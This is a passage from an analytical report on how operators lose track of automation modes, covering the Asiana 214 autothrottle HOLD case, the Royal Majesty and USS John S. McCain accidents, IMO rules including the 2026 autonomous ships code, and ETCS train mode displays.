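For the first 42 seconds of HOLD, the airspeed was above the target. Speed mode would also have kept the engines at or near idle, so the aircraft behaved much as the pilot flying expected. The mismatch was hidden, like the one in Bredereke and Lankenau's diagram, and the word HOLD on the annunciator was the main evidence of it. After 11:27:15 the airspeed dropped below the target and kept falling, and the crew had 35 seconds left before impact.

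The autothrottle nearly returned to speed mode by accident. About seven seconds after it went into HOLD, the pilot flying called for the flight director to be turned off. The obvious purpose of a flight director switch is to remove guidance symbols from a screen, but with the autopilot disconnected, having both flight directors off at once would also have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, and it would have maintained 137 knots. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both off for a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. The instructor turned off only the pilot flying's, so the autothrottle stayed in HOLD and did not respond to falling speed.

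### What the pilots believed

When the autothrottle changed mode, a green box surrounded the word HOLD for ten seconds, which the FAA's circular gives as an example of how long to highlight a change. None of the three pilots in the cockpit recalled seeing the change. An NTSB investigator wrote in HindSight (2014), an air safety magazine, that the pilot flying neither saw the annunciation nor realized that moving the levers would make the autothrottle stop controlling thrust.

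He told investigators that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed as long as it was on. He thought that if a pilot overrode the levers by hand, it would take over again when the pilot let go. He also expected it to add full power automatically at minimum speed, like a protection on his previous aircraft, the A320. He could not remember whether he had pressed the FLCH button and considered the question irrelevant, since he was flying by hand and the autothrottle was "always working".

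A pilot with these beliefs could have read HOLD and carried on. The word does not specify what is being held, and someone who expects the autothrottle to hold the speed might even find it reassuring.

Many of his colleagues knew no more than he did. One Asiana instructor thought the autothrottle would stay in speed mode if a pilot pulled the levers back in FLCH. Another did not know what mode it would be in if the pilot then disconnected the autopilot, while two others correctly answered HOLD. The airline's chief 777 pilot knew that HOLD gave no protection against low speed, but this was in the Boeing manual and not in the airline's training curriculum. A contractor who had taught in the 777 simulator since 2006 learned it only in 2012, when Boeing updated the manual.

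Robert Sumwalt, a member of the NTSB's board, thought the misunderstanding was common well beyond Asiana. In a separate statement, which Albright also reproduces, he described an FAA test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 who was alarmed in 2010 when the autothrottle of a Boeing 787, which worked in essentially the same way, did not maintain speed in HOLD. Boeing then added clearer guidance to the 787 manuals. Sumwalt also reported that a ground instructor had apparently told the pilot of flight 214 about three occasions when the autothrottle failed to maintain speed, but had called it an "anomaly" even though the system was working as designed. According to FlightGlobal, the head of training at a large 777 operator told the NTSB that he did not think crews widely knew about this behavior.

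### The NTSB's findings and Boeing's reply

In *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the NTSB identified the crew's errors as the probable cause of the crash. They mismanaged the descent, the pilot flying unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control, they did not monitor the airspeed adequately, and they were late to abandon the landing. One contributing factor was that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had inadequately described the complex automation, which made a mode error more likely. The others were the crew's nonstandard communication, the pilot flying's inadequate training in visual approaches, the instructor's inadequate supervision, and fatigue.

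Seven of the recommendations to the FAA in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) concern automation:

- Four would require Boeing to improve 777 training on the autothrottle's modes, including a demonstration of when it gives no low-speed protection, and would require airlines to use that training.
- One calls for an expert panel on how best to teach pilots about automated systems.
- One calls for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, leading to guidance on making cockpit automation more intuitive.
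- One calls for design requirements for an alert that warns of low energy, meaning too little speed and height to recover safely.

The NTSB did not ask for a more conspicuous display of HOLD mode in any of the seven recommendations. It recommended that Boeing clarify in the manual what the flight director switches do, and work on a modification to keep an aircraft's energy above a safe minimum.

Boeing disagreed that the automatic flight system had contributed to the crash. In a statement published by Australian Aviation, it said the system had been used on several models for more than 200 million flight hours and 55 million safe landings. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Boeing also said all the aircraft's systems had performed as designed. Asiana had argued that the autothrottle had major design flaws that misled pilots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic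 throttles in doomed flight* (2014), although both companies held the crew mainly responsible.

Boeing's landing figures are good evidence that crews seldom crash because of this system, but weaker evidence that crews understand it, since misunderstanding HOLD does no harm on any flight where a pilot watches the speed. The NTSB criticized a design that worked as intended but that trained pilots could not reliably predict.

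Boeing argued more convincingly that the crew could have prevented the accident by abandoning the landing, as Asiana's procedures required. At 500 feet the engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending much too fast, and either was reason enough to climb away. The crew also had an airspeed indicator, and lights beside the runway that turn red when an aircraft is too low. Pilots who missed all of this might have missed any annunciation. However, the NTSB noted that crews continue about 97 per cent of unstable approaches to a landing, so this crew's decision was ordinary.

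### Do pilots look at the annunciator?

The NTSB was not surprised that three pilots had missed the change to HOLD. Research had shown that pilots "frequently do not notice mode changes", especially unexpected ones, according to a passage Lacagnina quotes.

Much of that research goes back to one experiment by Randall Mumaw of Boeing with Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens, then at the University of Illinois. They published results in 2001 and 2007. *Automation Monitoring* (2000), an early presentation, describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. One of the experimenters acted as the second pilot. The researchers included several events to test the pilots' monitoring, recorded where they looked, and afterwards tested their understanding of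 the automation.

The pilots looked at basic instruments such as airspeed and altitude much more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and often missed mode changes that the system made by itself. Sometimes they looked at the new mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's path, partly because they did not fully understand complex modes. A brighter or larger annunciation could help pilots notice a mode, but can do little to correct a misunderstanding of what it does.

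Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker, who tracked the eyes of airline crews in 2006, found that crews kept track of the autopilot in a variety of ways and relied little on the annunciator. A pilot who does not look at a mode change may still know about it, for example from having selected the mode or from feeling the aircraft level off. Eye-tracking alone cannot show whether the pilot knows, because it records where people look and not what they take in. On flight 214, these other ways of keeping track were little help, because the pilot flying had not knowingly selected HOLD and for 42 seconds the aircraft's behaviour gave him little reason to suspect it.

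### Where "30 to 40 per cent" comes from

Rosenkrans took the figure in the previous section, that pilots miss 30 to 40 per cent of highlighted mode changes, from a paper that Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw of Boeing presented in Toulouse in 2004. In the passage he quotes, they attribute it to "Boeing research" without naming a study, giving the number of pilots or saying what counted as detection. The 747 simulator experiment is a plausible source, since Mumaw worked on both the experiment and the paper, but they do not link the figure to it in that passage. The figure is best treated as a rough indication from people who had seen the data.

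Even if the miss rate is known only roughly, a pilot is unlikely to notice every change in a long series. The A320 approach described earlier involved five changes to the annunciator. If a pilot misses 35 per cent of changes, and missing one does not affect the chance of missing the next, the chance of noticing all five is 0.65⁵, or about 12 per cent. It would be about 17 per cent with a miss rate of 30 per cent, and about 8 per cent with a miss rate of 40 per cent.

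The misses are unlikely to be independent, however. A tired or busy pilot will probably miss several changes in a row, and an alert one may catch them all. At the extreme, if a pilot notices either every change on an approach or none, the chance of noticing all five is 65 per cent. The true figure is probably between 12 and 65 per cent. The rate is also an average, and some changes are easier to miss than others. Pilots wait for the aircraft to capture the localizer and are likely to check that it has, whereas nobody on flight 214 was waiting for HOLD.

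Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, found that pilots' attention tends to move together. When the pilot flying looked less at the main flight display and more at the navigation display, the monitoring pilot did the same. Two pilots who each miss 35 per cent of changes may therefore both miss the same one considerably more often than the roughly 12 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

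### Stronger signals and simpler automation

An annunciation can prevent an accident only if the pilot looks at it, takes it in, knows what the mode will do in the present situation and acts in time. The crew of flight 214 did not look at the annunciation, and even if they had, the pilot flying probably would not have known what the mode would do. Most of the proposed remedies address only one or two of these steps.

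A stronger signal is the simplest remedy, but the 777 already highlighted HOLD for ten seconds, and a more prominent highlight would not have corrected the pilot's beliefs about the mode. Albright thinks HOLD was easy to overlook on a crowded display. In one small experiment, pilots showed signs of better awareness and shorter glances when the annunciator was moved to the panel where they select modes. *Design of a Display for Alerting Cockpit Automation Function Configuration Changes* (Sherry and Donnelly, 2019) describes modern cockpit automation as layers of functions added over the years, and proposes a dedicated display to alert crews when the automation changes its configuration.

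The NTSB preferred an alert about the danger itself, designed for approaches and taking account of speed, height and the time engines need to build up power. The 777 already had a low-airspeed alert, but Boeing had designed it for cruising flight. On flight 214 it sounded 11 seconds before impact, when the aircraft probably could no longer climb away. The alert the NTSB wanted would work even for a crew who had never heard of HOLD. It would need careful tuning, because aircraft slow down on every approach and crews learn to disregard an alarm that goes off too easily.

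Touch is another possible signal. The 777's autothrottle moves the thrust levers, and Albright argues that a pilot with a hand on them would have felt that they were at idle. The foot pedal in Sellen and colleagues' experiment worked on a similar principle. Idle was appropriate for the first 42 seconds, so the levers' position would have indicated a problem only after that.

Simplifying the automation would remove the need to notice HOLD. The 777 could add power automatically at low speed when the autothrottle was not engaged, but not when it was in HOLD. The NTSB's Roger Cox estimated that if this protection had been available in HOLD, it would probably have increased power about 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident, according to Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*. His estimate concerns only one accident,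 but it is more specific than the evidence for most of the other remedies. The seven-mode system that Boeing researchers presented would simplify the automation much more.

Some designers would keep the existing modes and change what the display explains about them. One recent proposal adds a screen with a simple graphic of what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. A pilot who selected FLCH with 3,000 feet set on the panel could see at once that the aircraft was about to climb. The screen is meant to help pilots understand the mode as well as notice it, and airlines could add it to existing aircraft. Its designers have so far reported only initial evaluations. They attribute the slow progress of earlier redesigns to economics, because manufacturers want to limit training costs and certification risk and to let pilots move between models without requalifying.

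### Call-outs and training

Asiana's procedures required pilots to call out their selections on the autopilot panel. Two and a half minutes before the change to HOLD, the instructor had called out "V/S" when the autopilot went into vertical speed mode. The pilot flying made no call when he selected FLCH, and the instructor, who was probably occupied with the flaps, did not notice. A call of "flight level change" might well have prompted the instructor to object that the panel was set for a climb. The NTSB recommended that Asiana reinforce the callout procedure.

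Calling out mode changes would not have revealed the autothrottle's HOLD mode, which nobody selected on the panel or saw. A busy crew is also likely to skip calls when modes are changing fastest. Spoken words can also be ambiguous. Three seconds after the autothrottle went into HOLD, the instructor said "speed", and the pilot flying answered with the target speed. Later the instructor said "it's low", and Lacagnina thinks the pilot flying took this to mean the flight path, because the pilot raised the nose and lost more speed.

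Training is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses what pilots know, and the NTSB relied on it heavily. It called for better teaching about the autothrottle. It also wanted Asiana's pilots to fly by hand more often, because it thought a practised pilot would have noticed the speed falling and added power. Researchers have also tried to teach monitoring as a skill. *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021) treats monitoring as "sensemaking", in which pilots decide where to look by asking questions about the aircraft's current situation instead of scanning the instruments in a fixed order.

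FAA guidance has moved in the same direction. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that a study the agency released in 2013 found mode awareness to be an increasingly common problem in accidents and incidents involving automation. In 2022 the FAA issued airlines an advisory circular on flightpath management. It treats hand flying, automation and monitoring as parts of a single task, controlling where the aircraft is going and how much energy it has. Under this approach, knowing the mode matters because it helps pilots do that task, and a pilot who has lost track of the mode can still catch the error by watching speed and height.

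Instructions have not always kept pilots from using FLCH, the mode that began the trouble on flight 214, late in an approach. A 777 operating manual used in Korea restricts its use after the final approach fix, where the last stage of an approach begins. Researchers who analyzed flight recorder data from Korean-operated 777s found 44 cases in two years in which crews used it after that point anyway. In many of these cases, the aircraft was too high and the crew wanted to descend quickly, as the pilot of flight 214 had.

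## Ships: the Royal Majesty and the USS John S. McCain

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Massachusetts on 10 June 1995, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it was. The letters showing where the autopilot was getting its positions were on a small screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat, whereas on Asiana flight 214 the word HOLD was on the main display in front of each pilot. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker after a sailor unintentionally moved control of the steering to the next console, and the crew thought the steering had failed. The aircraft rules contain little about the information these two crews lacked: where an autopilot is getting its positions and which station has control.

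### Thirty-three hours on estimates

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot was in navigation (NAV) mode, in which it followed a programmed track and used positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs the failure from a log of the receiver's data. At 12:52 the receiver lost the satellite signal because its antenna cable had come loose. It regained the signal for a few minutes shortly after 13:00, then lost it for the rest of the voyage.

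The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. The autopilot treated these estimates as satellite positions, so it no longer corrected for wind or current. Wind and sea from the east-northeast pushed the ship off its track at an average of about half a knot. At 22:25 the next evening, about 33 and a half hours after the signal was first lost, the ship grounded on a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket. (The NTSB's figure of "more than 34 hours" fits the time since the ship left the pier.) Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

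| Instrument | What it showed | Why it did not alert the officers |
|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver, in the chart room | "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no satellite solution) in very small letters, after one second of chirps | Officers at the console could not easily see or hear it |
| External GPS alarm | Nothing | The installer had not connected one |
| Autopilot console | Positions on the programmed track | The autopilot did not detect the receiver's change of mode |
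| Map on the radar screen | Ship within 200 metres of its track | It used the same estimates |
| Position alarm | Nothing | It compared two estimates based on the same speed and heading data |
| Loran-C, a receiver for land-based radio signals | The correct position, when the captain had it checked after the grounding | Officers treated it as a backup and did not compare it properly with the GPS |
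| Depth alarm | Nothing | It was still at zero metres, the setting for harbour |

The autopilot was in NAV mode throughout. The receiver changed mode, which changed what NAV mode did but not its name. A rule requiring the autopilot to display its own mode would therefore have made no difference on the Royal Majesty. The "Vertical Speed" mode that Degani and colleagues studied also had two behaviours under one name, but the cause was inside the autopilot.

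### Why the autopilot missed the change

Raytheon made the receiver and STN Atlas the autopilot. The two devices exchanged data in a standard industry format, which had codes for several positioning modes but none for dead reckoning. Raytheon therefore kept the GPS label on dead-reckoning positions and set a separate marker to show that they were invalid. STN Atlas expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank fields, and had not programmed the autopilot to check the marker. The NTSB thought that STN Atlas should have made the autopilot check it.

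The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if the GPS receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, the alarm would not sound however far the ship drifted, because the two positions would stay nearly identical.

The officers had reason to trust this alarm, because it usually sounded when brief interference made the GPS position jump. They had come to rely on it instead of checking the receiver for "DR" and "SOL", but it failed for a more serious fault that they had not met before. The NTSB describes this reliance on the alarm as a "primary/backup inversion", a term from a 1980 paper by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry.

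All the watch officers testified that they understood "DR" and "SOL" and had seen them before, so noticing the letters might well have been enough, unlike on flight 214. The officers copied coordinates from the same screen every hour to plot the ship's position on a chart, yet none of them noticed the letters. The NTSB suggested that the officers had learned to disregard the letters because they also appeared during brief interference. The hourly plotting could not reveal the error because it only transferred the GPS positions to paper.

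The crew had other clues near land. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar about when and where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but it was probably a different buoy, well to the west. The officer who relieved him told the captain he had seen the next buoy when he had not, and took no action when lookouts reported unfamiliar red lights and later blue and white water ahead. A persistent alarm would have revealed the fault soon after the ship left Bermuda, but even without one, ordinary watchkeeping could have prevented the grounding.

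The NTSB blamed overreliance on automation, poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's inaction. It wrote that the modes in use should be "clearly evident to the operator", as should any change of mode, and gave the Strasbourg crash as an example of mode confusion. Its main proposals on design were these:

- The US Coast Guard should ask the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that sets rules for merchant shipping, to require several independent position sources on integrated bridges. The system should compare them and alert the crew to invalid data or significant disagreements.
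- Designers should analyse how each component could fail and what would follow, and repeat the analysis if the final equipment differed from the original design.
- STN Atlas should alert crews to changes in a position receiver's accuracy, selection or mode.
- Raytheon's receivers should sound a continuous alarm until someone silences it.
- The industry's data format should include an explicit way to indicate dead reckoning.

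Comparing independent sources is probably the most valuable of these, because it can reveal a wrong position even when a receiver reports its mode incorrectly. A continuous alarm is better suited to a rare and serious failure than to the brief interruptions these officers were used to.

### USS John S. McCain: who had the steering

The McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC at 05:24 on 21 August 2017 while overtaking it in the Singapore Strait. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

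The crew steered the ship and set its engine power on touchscreens, and could transfer either function to a different station on the bridge. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* points out that they could also do this by accident. The Navy's investigation found that the captain had noticed the helmsman struggling to manage both functions. He ordered only thrust control moved to the lee helm, the station beside the helm, but the sailor carrying out the order transferred steering as well.

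The helmsman, whose controls no longer worked, reported a loss of steering. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains that steering was available the whole time. A control that has stopped responding feels the same whether the machinery has broken or another station has taken over, but the remedies differ. A crew with broken steering needs backup equipment, while this crew only needed to use the lee helm or take control back.

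According to the Navy, the transfer also returned the rudder to its central position. The helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right to keep a straight course, so the ship began turning left. The captain ordered the ship slowed, but the lee helmsman at first slowed only one of the two propeller shafts because the throttles were not linked. The uneven thrust increased the turn. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S. McCain Collision* reports that sailors in after steering, a compartment near the stern with its own controls, then briefly turned the rudder left, which also helped bring the ship into the tanker's path. According to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*, the crew could still have avoided the collision 30 seconds before it happened.

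The steering system had computer-assisted modes for normal use and a backup manual mode. The crew were using the backup mode, which had no safeguard against accidental transfers, so one station could take the steering without the other's agreement. The NTSB listed this feature as a contributing cause. The sailors needed to know both which station had control and which mode the system was in, because the mode determined how easily control could move between stations. The bridge team did not recognise the transfer in time, whatever the consoles displayed about which station had control.

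The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The USNI Blog lists the design of the bridge system and the crew's fatigue among the other issues the NTSB examined. Better training might have led the helmsman to suspect that control had been transferred, but a design that required the receiving station to accept control would have depended less on the crew suspecting a transfer.

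The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Navy, gCaptain reported. One was to issue permanent guidance to use the computer-assisted modes except in emergencies. The NTSB also recommended written procedures for transferring control of steering and thrust between stations, better training for the sailors at those stations, and using ASTM F1166, an established human-factors standard, when modernizing controls. It had cited an earlier edition of that standard in its Royal Majesty report.

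In 2019 the Navy announced it would replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones. Levers let a sailor see and feel that the two throttles are in different positions, so the change addresses the uneven thrust, but it does much less to show who controls the steering. As with the selector switches in the FAA's autopilot rule, a lever's position does not prove that the ship is following it.

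### What IMO rules required before and after

IMO usually writes its equipment standards in general terms, and technical bodies turn them into specifications that manufacturers can test against. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) gives IMO's standards legal force by requiring navigation equipment to meet them. Governments apply the convention to ships under their flags. The convention's rules and the related standards have gradually come to cover more of what the two crews needed to know.

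| Adopted | Equipment covered | What the crew must be shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Autopilots | Which method of steering is in operation |
| 1981 | Propulsion controls | Which location is in control of the propulsion machinery |
| November 1995 | GPS receivers | A warning when the receiver loses its position |
| 1998 | Track control systems, which steer along a planned route | The steering mode and the sources of position, heading and speed, continuously |
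| 2000 | Bridge design in general | The operational status of automated functions |
| 2004 | Navigation displays | The source of the data and whether they are valid |

Only the first two duties existed when the Royal Majesty grounded. The autopilot standard distinguished between methods of steering, such as automatic and manual, but did not cover the source of an autopilot's positions. IMO adopted its GPS standard five months after the accident. The 1998 standard for track control comes closest to what the officers needed because it also calls for a second, independent source to monitor the ship's position. That source is essential because a console could meet the display requirement by showing "GPS" and still mislead officers if the receiver labelled estimates as satellite positions.

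The 1981 rule on propulsion is an early requirement to show which station has control. It allows remote control from only one location at a time and requires an indicator at each location. However, it permits interconnected control positions within a location, so two consoles on a bridge may count as one location. It also doesn't cover steering. A merchant ship with consoles like the McCain's could probably comply without showing the helmsman that control of the steering had moved to the next console.

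None of these rules bound the McCain, because SOLAS exempts warships. Its chapter on navigation encourages governments to have their warships follow the rules as far as reasonable and practicable. The Navy's duties and the changes it made after the collision came from its own specifications and orders.

### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

IMO adopted its International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships in May 2026, and the text appears in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code covers cargo ships on which software or people elsewhere perform functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform. It has been in force since 1 July as a voluntary code for ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). A mandatory version should follow on 1 January 2032, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone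 with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*. The code excludes warships, so it would not cover a ship like the McCain.

The code uses "mode of operation" more broadly than the aircraft rules do, to describe whether a ship's functions are autonomous or remotely operated and whether people are on board. A ship might, for example, cross the ocean autonomously and enter port under remote control. The ship's operator must document which functions are autonomous or remote in each mode, who or what supervises them, and when the mode may change. But no clause expressly requires a screen, on the ship or ashore, to display the active mode, so an operator could look up what a mode involves and still have no direct indication that the ship is in it.

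The code is more explicit about who has control. Only one location may exercise control at a time, and the present control location must be "clearly indicated" both on board and in the remote operations centre. Remote operators must be able to know which systems they can control and where someone is exercising control from. These clauses would directly address the confusion on the McCain if the IMO applies them to individual consoles and functions. If "location" means only the ship or the centre, operators using two consoles in the same room could still make the same mistake. The transfer clauses do not expressly require the receiving operator to accept control, but the code calls for that person to have enough time and information to understand the situation before taking over.

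The code also requires notice of a fallback state, a predefined condition that the ship enters when it can no longer operate within its approved limits. The ship should be able to notify people on board and remote operators when it is entering this state and while it remains there. A fault like the Royal Majesty's might not put the whole ship into a fallback state. Under other clauses, faults that should trigger alerts include equipment failures that affect the ship's autonomous or remote functions and critical systems that exceed their design limits. These alerts would help only if the system could detect that the ship's positions were no longer coming from satellites.

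### The six questions applied to the autonomous ships code

The older SOLAS rule on propulsion is binding, but the new code is IMO's broadest attempt to ensure that operators know who or what is controlling a ship.

1. *Which states count as modes?* The operator must document every mode of operation, but the express duties to inform people cover only the control location and fallback states. The code does not mention armed modes.

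2. *Must the indication be continuous?* For control location, probably, since the code requires an indication of the "present" one. Notice of a fallback state must cover the time the ship spends in it.

3. *Must it report the system's actual state?* In effect, yes. Operators must know where someone is actually exercising control, and the software must give them accurate information. The code does not specify which component the indication must come from.

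4. *Must the system signal the changes it makes itself?* It should raise an alert when it enters a fallback state or recognizes the need to. The code requires no separate alert for an ordinary change of mode.

5. *How distinct must modes look?* Information must be unambiguous, and the indication of control location must be clear. The code sets no symbols, colours or vocabulary for either.

6. *Who tests whether operators understand?* The ship's flag state approves the design, and it or an organization it recognizes surveys the ship and the remote centre. Remote operators should take part in realistic trials before certification. This gives users a more definite role than the FAA's rule does, but the code sets no pass mark for their understanding.

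## European trains: a mode symbol fixed by law

On trains that use the European Train Control System (ETCS), EU law fixes both the symbol for each operating mode and its place on the driver's screen, whichever company built the equipment. The driver must also acknowledge some mode changes by pressing a button. If a change gives the driver more responsibility and the driver does not acknowledge it, the train may brake automatically. None of the aircraft and ship rules described so far makes the system intervene when an operator fails to acknowledge a mode change.

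### A mode as a division of responsibility

ETCS stops a train from going too fast or too far. Trackside equipment sends the train a movement authority, which is permission to run up to a certain point, along with the speed limits on the way. In level 1 it sends these at intervals, usually through beacons between the rails, and in level 2 it sends them continuously by radio. A computer on the train compares these limits with the train's speed and position, and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds them.

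The computer can protect the train only as far as it has information about the track ahead. When it has less information, the driver has to do more, and the mode determines how much. The *Generic ETCS Driver’s Handbook*, from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), explains the modes, and the table lists six of them. The numbers beginning with MO are catalogue numbers, and drivers see only the pictures.

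| Mode | Symbol when active | Symbol requesting acknowledgement | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervision | MO11 | None | Equipment is fully responsible for protecting the train; driver keeps to the permitted speed |
| On sight | MO07 | MO08 | Equipment enforces a speed limit; driver must be able to stop short of any obstacle in view |
| Staff responsible | MO09 | MO10 | Equipment enforces a maximum speed and distance; driver checks the track and points |
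| Shunting | MO01 | MO02 | Equipment enforces a speed limit; driver obeys signals and instructions |
| Trip | MO04 | MO05 | Equipment brakes the train, for instance because it has passed the end of its authority |
| Automatic driving | MO23 | None | A separate system drives; ETCS still protects the train |

The handbook's chapter *ETCS control elements (CNT)* lists 24 mode symbols. Fourteen indicate the active mode and appear in area B7, beside the speed dial. Eight ask the driver to acknowledge a mode and appear in area C1, below the dial. The driver can therefore distinguish a mode awaiting acknowledgement from the active mode by the symbol's position as well as its design.

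The symbols come from ERA's specification for the driver-machine interface, the screen and buttons in the cab. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1695* (2023) makes that specification binding by including it in a list of mandatory documents. ERA's specification overrides a general standard for cab displays, BSI's *Railway applications driver's cab design of displays for heavy rail vehicles*, wherever the two conflict on an ETCS display. The argument for the rule was interoperability, since a train crossing a border should not need a second set of equipment and its driver should not have to learn a second set of symbols. Unlike the airliner rule, which the Nagoya accident prompted, this rule did not result from a single accident.

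### One train, three mode changes

Suppose a train is standing on a level 2 line that has no lineside signals. It is in stand-by mode, and the equipment doesn't yet have a movement authority.

The first change is to staff responsible mode. The signaller gives the driver permission to start, and symbol MO10 appears in area C1 with a flashing frame. The train stays in stand-by until the driver acknowledges the symbol. According to ERA's *Staff responsible (SR)*, this requires holding the button for at least two seconds. MO09 then appears in area B7. Once the train is moving, the driver must check that the track is free and the points are correctly set, and must normally drive slowly enough to stop within the visible stretch of track.

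When the trackside equipment later sends a movement authority, the train changes to full supervision. ERA's *Full Supervision (FS)* explains that the driver cannot select this mode, because the onboard equipment enters it automatically once it has the information it needs. The symbol MO11 replaces MO09, and the driver does not have to acknowledge the change.

Further on, the train approaches a section that another train may be occupying. The symbol MO08 appears as a request to acknowledge on sight mode. If the driver presses the button, the mode changes at once, before the train reaches the section. Otherwise, the train stays in full supervision until the section begins, then changes to on sight mode anyway. According to ERA's *On Sight (OS)*, the driver then has five more seconds to acknowledge before the equipment applies the service brake, which is used for ordinary braking. The equipment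 releases the brake when the driver acknowledges, unless there is another reason for braking.

At 30 km/h a train covers about 42 metres in five seconds. A driver who missed the request could travel that far, plus the braking distance, on possibly occupied track while still expecting the equipment to account for any train ahead. The speed limit for on sight mode applies throughout, and the equipment may brake immediately if the train enters too fast. The five seconds are a compromise between catching an inattentive driver and avoiding braking whenever a driver is slow to reach the button.

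### When the driver has to acknowledge

The train prompted the driver for acknowledgement before the driver took on more work, but not when the equipment took over. UNISIG's *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis for DMI-Subsystem in Application Level 2* (2024) shows that this is the general pattern. UNISIG is a group of signalling manufacturers that includes Alstom, Hitachi Rail and Siemens.

| Change | When the driver acknowledges | If the driver does not |
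|---|---|---|
| To on sight, for a section ahead | Before the change | Train stays in full supervision until it reaches the section |
| To on sight, at the current location | After the change | Equipment brakes after a set time |
| To shunting, on an order from the trackside at the current location | After the change | Equipment brakes after a set time |
| To staff responsible, at the start of a journey | Before the change | Train stays in its current mode |
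| To staff responsible, after the driver uses the override | Not required | |
| To shunting, selected by the driver | Not required | |
| To automatic driving, selected by the driver | Not required | |

The last three rows also fit the pattern, because the driver has just asked for the change. Trip needs no acknowledgement either, because the equipment has to brake at once. However, the driver must acknowledge before the train can enter the next mode, post trip.

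ERA's *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) defines a driver's acknowledgement as confirmation that the driver "has taken into account" the information on the screen. The equipment can detect only that someone pressed the button. UNISIG's list of possible failures includes a driver who "presses the button without notice". A driver who acknowledges dozens of requests a week may well start to do it out of habit. The two-second hold for staff responsible mode makes an accidental press less likely, but a driver can hold the button out of habit too.

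Still, the acknowledgement requires a response, which the green box around HOLD on Asiana flight 214 did not. The box disappeared after ten seconds whether or not anyone had looked, whereas ETCS soon applies the brakes if the driver fails to respond to the on sight request. An acknowledgement would have helped less with the pilot's misunderstanding of HOLD, since he could have acknowledged the mode and still misunderstood it.

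Other parts of the screen also indicate the mode. In on sight and staff responsible modes, the screen shows the permitted speed and the distance to the next target only if the driver asks for them. A driver who overlooked the small symbol in area B7 might still notice that the dial looked emptier than before.

### Automatic driving

Baseline 4, the newest set of ETCS specifications, adds a mode in which a separate system, automatic train operation (ATO), controls the traction and brakes while the driver stays in the cab. In this mode, as defined in ERA's *Automatic driving mode*, ETCS still fully protects against overspeed and overrun.

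Only the driver can start automatic driving. ERA's *Automatic Driving (AD)* describes two kinds of indication, one for the ETCS mode and one for the state of the ATO. The screen first shows "ATO selected", then "ATO ready for engagement" once the conditions are right. When the driver presses the button, the symbol MO23 appears in area B7 and the ATO indication changes to "ATO engaged". The driver needs both indications because ETCS can stay in automatic driving mode for a few seconds after the ATO has disengaged.

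"Ready" resembles an armed mode on an airliner, except that the driver must engage the ATO. The danger is therefore that a driver may see "ready", assume the train is driving itself, and do nothing. ETCS would still enforce the speed limits, so the likely result is a delay or unexpected braking.

When a condition the ATO needs is no longer met, the screen shows "ATO disengaging" and a warning sounds. For five seconds the ATO keeps following its last speed plan without adding power. If the condition returns within that time, the ATO re-engages automatically. Otherwise it applies the full service brake until the train stops or the driver takes over by braking or pressing the disengage button. This handover fails safely because a stationary train is usually in a safe state, which has no equivalent for an aircraft.

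The rules for the driver's controls would also have prevented the struggle at Nagoya. If the driver brakes, the ATO disengages. If the driver pushes the lever to add power, this has no effect on the ATO, but a warning sounds until the lever is back in neutral.

Automatic driving also changes the meaning of the speed display. In other modes, the pointer changes colour if the train is going too fast while slowing to a lower speed. In automatic driving it stays white, and ETCS silences several of the usual warning sounds and holds back one kind of service brake command. This spares the driver repeated alarms when the system is running close to the limit by design. But a white pointer is then no longer a sign that the train is slowing as it should, so the driver has to know the mode to read the dial.

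### What the symbol leaves out

When a train first enters full supervision, the equipment may not have a description of the track under the train's whole length. MO11 alone does not show this, but the screen adds the words "Entering FS". In this state, the driver remains responsible for any speed restriction the description does not cover. One mode name therefore covers two situations, as with the "Vertical Speed" mode that Degani and colleagues studied. ETCS at least distinguishes the two on the screen, but its wording suggests a passing formality more than a duty for the driver.

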